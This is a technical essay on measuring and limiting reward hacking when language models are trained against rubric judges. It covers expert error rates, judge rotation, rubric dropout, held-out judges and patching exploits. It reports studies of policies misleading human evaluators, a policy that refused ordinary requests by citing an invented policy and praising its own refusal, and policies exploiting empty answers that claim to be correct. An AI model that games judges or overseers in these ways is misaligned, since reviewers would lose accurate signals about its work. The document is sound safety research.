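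Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the two groups also had different kinds of reference labels. Senior engineers had scored the 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39. Fifteen directories is also a very small sample. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was above 56%.

The safe rule is to have an expert label a fresh random sample of responses from the checkpoint under audit, and to calculate the correction from those labels alone. The automated scores must also be for that checkpoint's responses. Labels from earlier checkpoints can help tune the scorer, choose its weight and decide how to divide the responses into groups. If they lead to poor choices, the bound becomes looser but remains valid.

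## When the experts themselves make mistakes

The bounds so far assume that the expert's verdict is correct. But experts miss some over-credited responses (here, those whose true severity exceeds the audit's threshold) and wrongly flag some sound ones, so their sensitivity and specificity are below 100%, like those of an automated detector.

### The floor set by false alarms

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are over-credited, and experts have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. Among 10,000 responses, they would flag 80 of the 100 bad ones and 297 of the 9,900 sound ones. The reported rate would be about 3.8%, and nearly four-fifths of the flags would be false alarms. Even a policy with no exploitation would appear to have a rate of 3%.

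More reviews narrow the interval, but it stays around the same wrong number. A typical 95% interval runs from 2.9% to 4.6% with 2,000 reviews and from 3.5% to 4.0% with 20,000.

For an upper bound, false alarms are safer than missed faults because they raise the bound rather than lower it. With these error rates, the two effects cancel when 13% of responses are over-credited. Experts report too much exploitation below that level and too little above it.

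### What a correction needs

If the auditor knows the experts' error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction works for people as it does for automated detectors, and recovers the true rate of 1% from the reported 3.8%. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. Assuming 98% instead of 97% would give 2.3%, and assuming 96% would give a negative rate.

Choi and colleagues extend the correction to human reviewers and show that reviewing more responses does not eliminate uncertainty about the reviewers' error rates. If the auditor estimates specificity from 300 responses known to be sound, this alone adds a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the true rate of 1%. In open-ended work, only other experts can establish that those 300 responses are sound.

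If each response gets only one expert verdict and the experts' error rates are unknown, the true rate of exploitation can't be determined. Experts would report a rate of 3.8% if there were no exploitation and they wrongly flagged 3.8% of responses (a specificity of 96.2%). They would report the same rate if 7.6% of responses were exploitative and they caught half of them (a sensitivity of 50%) with no false alarms.

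To put an upper bound on the true rate, the auditor needs only a lower limit on the experts' sensitivity. False alarms can only raise the reported rate, so the true rate cannot exceed the reported rate divided by the sensitivity. If experts clear all 200 sampled responses, the reported rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. The bound on the true rate is then 1.9% if sensitivity is at least 80%, 3.0% if it is at least 50%, and 7.4% if it is at least 20%.

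### Estimating error rates from agreement

Statisticians have methods for estimating error rates without knowing the true answers. Dawid and Skene published one for groups of observers in 1979, and Hui and Walter published one for pairs of medical tests in 1980. Both are latent-class methods, which treat the true status of each case as a hidden variable. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* describes latent-class modelling as the most widely used alternative when no definitive test is available.

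Hui and Walter's method needs two raters and two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies it to blood tests, lists its three assumptions. For an audit they become:

- Over-crediting is more common in one population than in the other.
- Each expert has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.
- The experts' errors are conditionally independent: for a response whose true status is known, one expert's verdict gives no further information about the other's.

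Suppose experts A and B both read the same large samples from an untrained model and a trained policy:

| | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 12.5% | 35.0% |
| Flagged by B | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Flagged by both | 6.05% | 22.7% |
| Expected overlap if verdicts were unrelated | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| Excess overlap | 4.05 points | 10.8 points |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true prevalence in the two populations, and let J be an expert's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Under the assumptions, the experts agree more often than chance only because both respond to the true status of the response:

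excess overlap = p(1 − p) × J_A × J_B

A's flag rate rises by 22.5 points between the populations, which equals J_A(p₂ − p₁). B's rises by 18 points, which equals J_B(p₂ − p₁). Multiplying the two gives 4.05% = J_A × J_B × (p₂ − p₁)². Dividing each excess overlap by this product removes the experts' error rates from the equations:

p₁(1 − p₁) = (p₂ − p₁)² and p₂(1 − p₂) = 2.67 × (p₂ − p₁)²

These equations have two solutions. In the first, prevalence is 10% in the untrained model and 40% in the trained policy. In the second, it is 90% and 60%. The auditor rejects the second solution because it would make both experts worse than guessing. The first gives J_A = 22.5/30 = 0.75 and J_B = 18/30 = 0.6. Subtracting the extra flags caused by real faults gives A a false-alarm rate of 12.5% − 0.75 × 10% = 5%, and adding J_A to this gives a sensitivity of 80%. The same steps give B a false-alarm rate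 of 10% and a sensitivity of 70%.

With three or more experts, one population is enough to estimate their error rates. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess about whether each response is over-credited, such as the majority vote, and uses it to calculate each expert's error rates. It then recalculates how likely each response is to be over-credited, giving more weight to more reliable experts, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

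Real samples are noisy, so the estimates can need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, calculates that 50,000 samples would measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points. The required sample size depends on the prevalences and the tests, but an audit with 200 responses is unlikely to come close to that precision.

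Comparing an untrained model with a trained policy is also risky, because training may lower the experts' sensitivity by making faults harder to spot. Splitting one checkpoint's responses by medical topic may be safer if the experts know both topics equally well.

### Two experts persuaded by the same answer

Suppose a trained policy answers the daughter in confident clinical language. It cites a guideline, explains the drug interaction correctly and tells her to watch for the warning signs of bleeding, but doesn't say what they are. Two physicians read the answer separately. Both know the signs so well that they fill them in from memory and mark the criterion as met.

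Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are over-credited. Fifty have plain faults, and each physician independently catches 80% of those. The other 50 are polished like the answer above, and both physicians miss them all. Also suppose that neither physician raises false alarms. Each then flags 40 responses, and 32 of these are the same. Because B caught 32 of the 40 that A flagged, a method that assumes independent errors would estimate B's sensitivity at 80% and the number of over-credited responses at 40/0.8 = 50. B's true sensitivity is 40%, since B flagged only 40 of the 100 over-credited responses.

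The physicians disagree on only 16 of the 1,000 responses, so nothing in the data looks wrong. Adding a third physician who is persuaded by the same answers would make the estimate look more certain but would not correct it.

Experts' errors can be related even if they share no blind spot. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that independence can fail because every test's sensitivity depends on how severe the condition is, and that ignoring this biases estimates of accuracy and prevalence. Over-crediting is likewise easier to catch when it is severe. If each physician independently catches 95% of 50 severe cases and 35% of 50 mild ones, the method estimates about 82 bad responses instead of the actual 100, and a sensitivity of 79% instead of 65%.

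Analysts can add terms for related errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does so for two antibody tests that measure the same biological process. But each term adds an unknown, and two experts with two populations supply only enough data to estimate the original six. The auditor then needs more raters, outside knowledge of the error rates, or a different kind of check, such as a text search for named warning signs.

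### How often experts agree

In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench, macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 57 to 73, depending on the conversation's theme. Individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the 22.5% disagreement rate by just 0.06 points.

Experts in finance and law agreed somewhat more. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), pairs of experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Agreement between the experts was 81.3 by macro-F1 and 0.589 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two of the three model judges tested agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In a separate check of the rubrics, experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of criteria. They seem to agree more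 easily on what an answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it.

If half of the criteria are met, and the experts' errors are independent and equally common in both directions, a kappa of 0.589 means that each expert is wrong on about 12% of the criteria. Shared errors would raise the kappa, so the true error rate could be higher.

An expert's errors on individual criteria add up. Suppose a sound response meets all eight equally weighted criteria, but an expert wrongly rejects each one 12% of the time. The expert would find some over-crediting in 64% of such responses, severity above 0.25 in 6%, and severity above 0.5 in only 0.1%. When experts are fallible, a prevalence that counts any over-crediting is therefore almost meaningless. Scattered mistakes affect prevalence much less when the threshold is high.

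### When experts disagree without being wrong

A physician who overlooks a sentence that names the warning signs has made a mistake, and pointing to the sentence would correct it. Two physicians who have read every word may still disagree about whether "get help if you see any bleeding" deserves credit, because they are applying different standards. Neither has made an error that more evidence could correct.

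In HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Clearer prompts might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but these categories explained only about 3% of its variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unclear how much disagreement came from lasting differences in standards and how much from momentary lapses.

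When experts apply different standards, an upper bound on the rate of over-credit applies only to the standard used to flag the responses. If a strict expert flags 14 of 200 responses and a lenient one flags 4 of the same 200, the 95% upper bounds are 10.7% and 4.5%, and both can be correct. The auditor could write a stricter definition of over-credit before the review, or publish both figures.

Another option is to bound how often a physician drawn at random from a stated pool would flag a response. Each sampled response goes to a randomly assigned physician. This requires no single correct standard, but it does require many physicians. Even if differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation, 200 reviews split between two physicians are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, by the design-effect formula. Split among 20 physicians, they are equivalent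 to about 164. The bound describes the pool's judgement, including any mistake the whole pool makes.

### Answers that training has made more convincing

Experts' sensitivity may also fall as the policy trains. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two seven-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a policy against a reward model that imitates human ratings. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

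| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the outputs, but accuracy barely improved. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. In the programming task, students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

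Such a change could make a worsening policy look better. In the first row of the table, evaluators' sensitivity to wrong answers fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. If 10% of a model's answers were wrong both before and after training, and evaluators raised no false alarms, they would mark 5.9% of answers as wrong before training and 3.5% after.

The experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the reward models for the story questions never received the story. The policy received such a short extract that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable from it, so it could learn to sound right on those questions but not to answer them correctly.

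Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used a newer base model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. With the newer model but the original shortened text, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

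The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, but they are still evidence that a policy can mislead people when its reward model could not check its claims. A judge that scores medical answers without access to the cited sources has a similar limitation, so auditors should measure experts' sensitivity on the trained policy's own answers.

### Making expert review more reliable

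Reviewers should not see the judge's score, because it could influence their own. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked answers without seeing one another's marks or the automated grader's. An auditor should also hide which checkpoint wrote each response. Even with this blinding, a response's persuasive wording can still influence reviewers.

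Double review helps if the experts' errors are independent. With the original error rates and a true prevalence of 1%, the rule for combining verdicts makes a large difference:

| When a response counts as over-credited | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert flags it | 80% | 97% | 3.8% |
| Either of two experts flags it | 96% | 94.1% | 6.8% |
| Both experts flag it | 64% | 99.9% | 0.7% |
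| Two experts review it, and a third settles any disagreement | 90% | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last rule almost removes the floor, and the third expert has to read only about 6% of responses. It doesn't catch polished answers that persuade all the experts. Experts who discuss a response before marking it may also lose the independence the rule depends on.

More time and better tools could help experts judge persuasive answers. The correct answers to the story questions came from people who had no time limit. In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark had about 34. A medical reviewer could be given the cited guidelines and required to quote the passage that satisfies each criterion. A physician who had to quote the named warning signs would notice that there were none. But the extra work leaves time for fewer reviews,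 so the sampling bound gets looser.

Auditors can measure experts' sensitivity by hiding planted cases, which are responses of known severity, among the ordinary ones. For example, an auditor could replace the named warning signs in a sound warfarin answer with vague advice. If experts find 40 of 50 planted faults, their sensitivity to such faults is at least 66% with 97.5% confidence. If they also find no faults in 200 randomly drawn responses, the rate at which they would report faults is below 1.8% with the same confidence. Dividing the second bound by the first gives an upper bound on the true rate of about 2.8% with 95% confidence overall, compared with 1.5% for an infallible expert.

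This bound holds only if experts catch real faults at least as often as planted ones, which is doubtful because the policy's faults have already survived selection by a judge. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automated detector. It was almost perfect at identifying flawed code from another model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the errors of their own trained model. Exploits from earlier checkpoints would make more realistic planted cases if experts without a time limit have confirmed their severity. But these cases still can't be used to measure how often reviewers miss a kind of exploit that nobody has yet found.

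## Rotating judges and keeping one out of training

Expert review measures exploitation after a policy has learned it. A developer can also make exploitation earn less reward during training by changing the judge, its prompt or its criteria from step to step. Rotation may leave less exploitation for experts to find, but it doesn't measure what remains, so developers often keep another judge out of training to measure it.

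### What an exploit earns from a pool of judges

Suppose a developer has four judges and draws one at random for each training step. If judge j accepts an exploit with probability qⱼ, the exploit's average reward is

(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) / 4

When training rotates evenly among four judges, a private exploit that one judge accepts 90% of the time and the other three accept 2% of the time gets an average reward of (0.90 + 3 × 0.02)/4 = 0.24. A shared exploit that all four accept 50% of the time gets 0.50. Training against the vulnerable judge alone would favour the private exploit. Under rotation, the shared exploit gets about twice the reward of the private one, so rotation suppresses exploits of a single judge's weaknesses but leaves exploits of weaknesses that all the judges share.

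The policy will still learn a private exploit that earns a reward of 0.24, only more slowly, if using it doesn't reduce the reward from anything else. But if the exploit takes up space that honest content could use to earn 0.30, using it lowers the total reward, while using the shared exploit still raises it.

The same judge has to score all the responses in a GRPO group. Otherwise a response could get a positive advantage just because the most lenient judge scored it.

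### Averaging scores and requiring agreement

A developer who can afford four judge calls per response could average the scores, or give credit only when all four judges accept. The table adds a sound answer that each judge accepts 90% of the time:

| Rule | Private exploit | Shared exploit | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable judge only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One judge drawn at random | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
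| Average of four judges | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All four must accept, verdicts independent | under 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| All four must accept, verdicts overlap as much as possible | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Averaging the judges' scores gives the same expected reward as rotating the judges, and with less noise, but it takes four times as many judge calls. The two methods can still train a policy differently, because GRPO rescales each judge's scores separately under rotation, whereas in an average the judge with the widest spread of scores has the most influence.

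Requiring unanimity almost eliminates the private exploit. Its effect on the shared exploit depends on whether the judges accept the same instances. If each judge accepted independently with probability 0.5, the exploit would earn 0.06. If the judges all accept the same polished phrasings and all reject the others, it still earns 0.50.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of two judges by training Qwen3-4B-Base, an open four-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics. Training on the average of the ratings from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a HealthBench score of 30.7%. Training with each judge alone produced 29.6% and 33.8%, so averaging did worse than using the better judge alone.

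The researchers then added a filter that gave a response the average reward of the rest of its group, and so an advantage of zero, whenever its two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. The filter affected about 5% of responses and raised the score to 34.7%. Their best policy was trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, and the training also gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident. This policy scored 36.4%, compared with 33.9% for the best single judge. Such a filter removes the reward for an exploit that only one judge accepts, but has no effect on an exploit that both accept.

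The size of the benefit is uncertain. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the score was 31.4% with no filter, 33.0% with the 30% threshold, and 27.3% with a 35% threshold. The 35% threshold neutralized only 2% of responses, which is unlikely to have lowered the score by four points, so much of the difference between these runs may be chance. The researchers also chose the medical threshold on prompts that were part of the final test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with an answer key, the best pair scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not significant across five training runs. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also warn that the filter can discard cases where one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses.

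### How often judges make the same mistakes

Whether a pool helps depends on how many of its members' errors are private. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab analyse J judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their average score has variance

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging four judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 25% of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 50%. The design-effect formula for reviews of the same prompt also applies here, so J judges whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges.

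*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the reference answer for each item. The nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict. Some items were ambiguous even to people, but this ambiguity explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

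More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
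| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and the five open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The errors of leading models from different providers were about as correlated as those of the three Gemini models, so using judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Mixing leading models with open-weight ones added the most independent information, with an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. Training the same judge twice added very little, as two Qwen judges that differed only in their random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

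*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds higher correlation among accurate models, but finds that a common developer or base architecture raises it as well. The studies used different models and tasks, so a developer should measure the correlation on its own prompts. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper kind of automated judge and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Both kinds tended to score below human raters, though, and a policy can't exploit errors that lower its score.

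All these correlations come from fixed sets of answers, and training can make shared errors more common.

### Rotating prompts and rubric criteria

Calling several judges is expensive, so some developers keep one judge and vary its prompt. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools, includes a judge that receives a randomly drawn prompt on each call, so that a policy cannot fit one fixed wording. This judge is meant mainly for evaluation, because calling it for every training response would be slow. Rotating prompts removes only the errors that depend on wording. In Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench data, errors were no more correlated between judges with the same style of prompt than between judges with different styles, which suggests that shared errors have other causes.

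The rubric dropout method of Yang and colleagues removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. It always keeps at least three criteria; the medical rubrics averaged about 30. All 16 responses to a prompt lose the same criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger one. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench's hard prompts and the science policies on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, without dropout and with about half of the criteria dropped:

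| Model size and domain | Stronger judge's score | Proxy–gold gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% → 30.1% | 40.3 → 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4% → 57.4% | 37.2 → 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% → 26.2% | 46.9 → 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6% → 43.7% | 46.6 → 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% → 16.3% | 50.0 → 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% → 37.8% | 48.1 → 43.9 |

Dropout slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. In the 8B science runs, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 with or without dropout. By step 600, the score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Dropout's advantage persisted when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training data.

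The pool calculation does not explain this result. Averaged over many random selections, each criterion counts for roughly the same share of the reward as it does in the full rubric, so dropout does not lower the reward for exploiting one criterion relative to the reward for honest work. Dropping a fraction f of the criteria multiplies the expected advantage, before GRPO's standardization, by 1 − f. Dropout also adds noise, especially to responses whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. This may slow the learning of narrow shortcuts, but Yang and colleagues offer the idea only as an intuition.

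Dropping criteria independently works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria reward the same vague safety advice and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping them as a block removes the reward half the time. Block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording, raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons.

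These figures come from one training run per setting, except for the 4B medical model with ordinary dropout, which had two. One scored 26.2%, as in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. The apparent three-point gain could therefore be chance, and so could the smaller gains elsewhere. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but even there the training judge over-credited 29.5% of all criteria by the stronger judge's standard. Dropout changes which criteria count but not the judge, so a response that makes the judge lenient about everything still raises the reward.

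### When the held-out judge is also fooled

In these experiments the stronger judge revealed a decline that the training judge missed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this kind of check can fail. The paper's stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 and never supplied the reward in policy training, but it did label the data used to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, as they had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

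The researchers then trained policies from three small open models against each kind of judge and tested them on 1,000 other prompts. With judges that did not reason, most policies reached the maximum score from their training judge while their score from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger judge, fell. Larger training judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gpt-oss-120b score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, as if the policies had become much better.

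The answers of the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had become useless. Asked to write about habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented policy against such writing, marked the end of its answer, and added a note praising the refusal. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions to target this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still rewarded it.

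The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy had an 89.6% win rate in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2. It won only 39.1% of comparisons on the benchmark's hard prompts, and policies trained from the other two models did worse on the benchmark. But Llama-3.1-8B learned a related strategy when the researchers trained it with a reasoning judge that compared answers, and that strategy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

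The stronger judge's role in creating the training judges seems to have mattered. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores but not on its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b no longer overrated the resulting policies. Measuring agreement on ordinary answers did not reveal the problem. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, one judge that used rubrics without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b at 89.7 and the 8B reasoning judge at 89.3, but of the two, only the reasoning judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b overrated.

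A developer should therefore avoid using a model as the held-out judge if it supplied labels or reasoning for the training judge. The result with GPT-4.1 shows that even a judge with no such connection can be fooled.

### What a held-out judge can bound

Suppose the training judge credits 1,000 criteria and a held-out judge rejects 300 of them. If all 300 rejections are right, at least 30% of the credits are false. If experts find that only 90% of the rejections are right, at least 27% are false. Some of this over-crediting may predate training.

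The 700 credits that both judges accept could all be sound or all be false. Even if every rejection is right, the scores are compatible with any total share of false credits from 30% to 100%. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this limit. Any set of judges' scores would be the same if the true quality of some answers were lower and every judge's error on those answers were higher by the same amount. Determining which description is correct takes outside evidence or an assumption about the errors, however many judges are used.

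Expert labels can supply the missing upper bound. If experts review a random 200 of the 700 agreed credits and find 10 false ones, the binomial bound on the false share is 8.3% with 95% confidence, or about 58 of the 700. Counting all 300 rejections as correct gives at most 358 false credits out of 1,000, or 35.8%. The calculation again assumes that the experts are right.

Correlation figures help in choosing the held-out judge but cannot replace those labels. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on this share of cases:

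e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

The averages from Hossain and colleagues imply that one of the three leading models, each from a different company, would repeat about 60% of another's errors, while a leading model checking an open-weight judge would repeat only about 14%. These figures suggest pairing a weaker training judge with a much stronger held-out one, as Yang and colleagues did. But an auditor cannot assume that the held-out judge will catch 86% of a trained policy's exploits, because the 14% estimate comes from ordinary answers.

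### Choosing a checkpoint uses up the judge's independence

In the 8B science run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% between steps 400 and 600. Stopping near the peak would have raised the score much more than dropout did. A held-out judge is therefore useful for choosing a checkpoint, but using it this way biases its score for that checkpoint upwards.

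Some of that bias is luck. Suppose a developer evaluates 30 equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 30 scores will be about 4.1 points too high on average. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on this effect for a search that picks the best of K answers to a prompt, and the same argument applies to checkpoints:

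average overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

Here v is the variance of the errors, which are assumed to be roughly normal with mean zero. The limit grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from 5.2 points for 30 to 6.8 points for 300. Neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar errors, which makes the actual overstatement smaller. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes the part of the overstatement that came from the choice of prompts.

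Fresh prompts do not remove the held-out judge's biases. Suppose checkpoint A deserves 60% and the judge scores it correctly. Checkpoint B deserves 57%, but the judge over-credits the style of its answers by 5 points. The developer chooses B because it scored 62%, and the same judge will again give it about 62% on new prompts. The developer has therefore selected for exploiting the held-out judge, even though no training update used that judge's scores.

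A judge is no longer held out once a developer uses its scores to set a dropout fraction, choose between training judges or decide when to rewrite a rubric. The auditor then needs either another judge that influenced none of these choices or expert labels on a random sample drawn after the checkpoint was fixed.

Keeping one judge out of training weakens the training pool relatively little. If the developer in the four-judge example removed one of the three resistant judges from the rotation, the private exploit's average reward would rise from 0.24 to 0.31, and the shared exploit would still earn 0.50. The reserved judge would also accept the shared exploit half the time, so experts would still have many instances to find even if that judge were kept entirely separate from training.

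## Updating the judge against the policy's exploits

Random rotation changes the judge regardless of what the policy has learned. A developer can instead read responses from the current checkpoint, find a pattern that receives undeserved reward, change the judge or the rubric to stop rewarding it, and repeat the process as training continues. People can do this by hand, or a second model can learn to find faults while the policy trains. A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and have an opponent argue against each answer before the judge decides.

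None of these methods replaces an audit, and every change to the judge or rubric also changes what an earlier audit's bound refers to.

### What one patch changes

Suppose the developer in the warfarin example notices that the judge is lenient about warning signs, and instructs it to quote two named signs before it credits that criterion. Response A loses the false credit with a weight of 3, and its reward falls from 1.0 to 0.7. It keeps the false credit with a weight of 2, for a clotting test it never mentions. The physician's score is still 0.5, so severity falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Response A now ties with B, which deserves 0.7, and still beats C, which deserves the same 0.5 as A. Training therefore still favours vague advice to call the pharmacist.

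Some exploits are hard to separate from good work. Wahi describes a system in which an automated optimizer rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer produced instructions that added a boilerplate preamble full of them to every explanation. The preamble broke no rule, though it contributed nothing to the explanations. Instructing the judge to ignore those keywords would also make it ignore them in explanations that used them properly.

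### Which exploit a policy finds first

A developer who knows of several weaknesses has to decide which to patch first. The false-positive rate of the judge is an obvious way to rank them, but training can reinforce only what the policy already produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two factors in a measure called exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

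This is the number of falsely rewarded responses that the pattern should produce per step at the start of training.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with a reference answer and supplied the only reward. A separate rule-based checker, which did not affect training, recorded which answers were correct. The researchers studied 14 patterns, all empty answers that some judges accept, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. The original model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers taught it the patterns in a short fine-tuning stage, with each appearing in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of outputs that used it and were wrong but accepted by the judge had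 risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12. It also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of those runs and the highest share of responses in 2, but in 5 it had neither.

Six further runs planted only two patterns each, chosen so that exposure would disagree with one of its factors. The figures for one of them, with 256 responses per step, were:

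| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claim of correctness that promises a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The policy exploited the first pattern at step 60, although the judge accepted the second more readily. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. It also roughly predicted when, because doubling a pattern's exposure about halved the number of steps before the policy exploited it. The forecast for the run in the table was step 82, with a 90% interval from step 44 to step 153.

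Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the judges accepted about a fifth of early responses. In a group of eight responses with an acceptance rate of q, GRPO gives each rewarded response an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

which is about 1.8 when q is 21% and 0.7 when q is 64%. A false credit is worth more when most of the other answers fail. A developer looking for exploits should therefore start with the prompts on which the policy usually scores badly.

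### What happens after the patch

To simulate a perfect patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern whatever the judge decided. Before training, they recorded their predictions of which pattern the policy would exploit first. Exposure predicted this pattern correctly in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none.

All four policies still learned to exploit the judge. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy had never depended on that pattern and exploited the same one as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, and the rule delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

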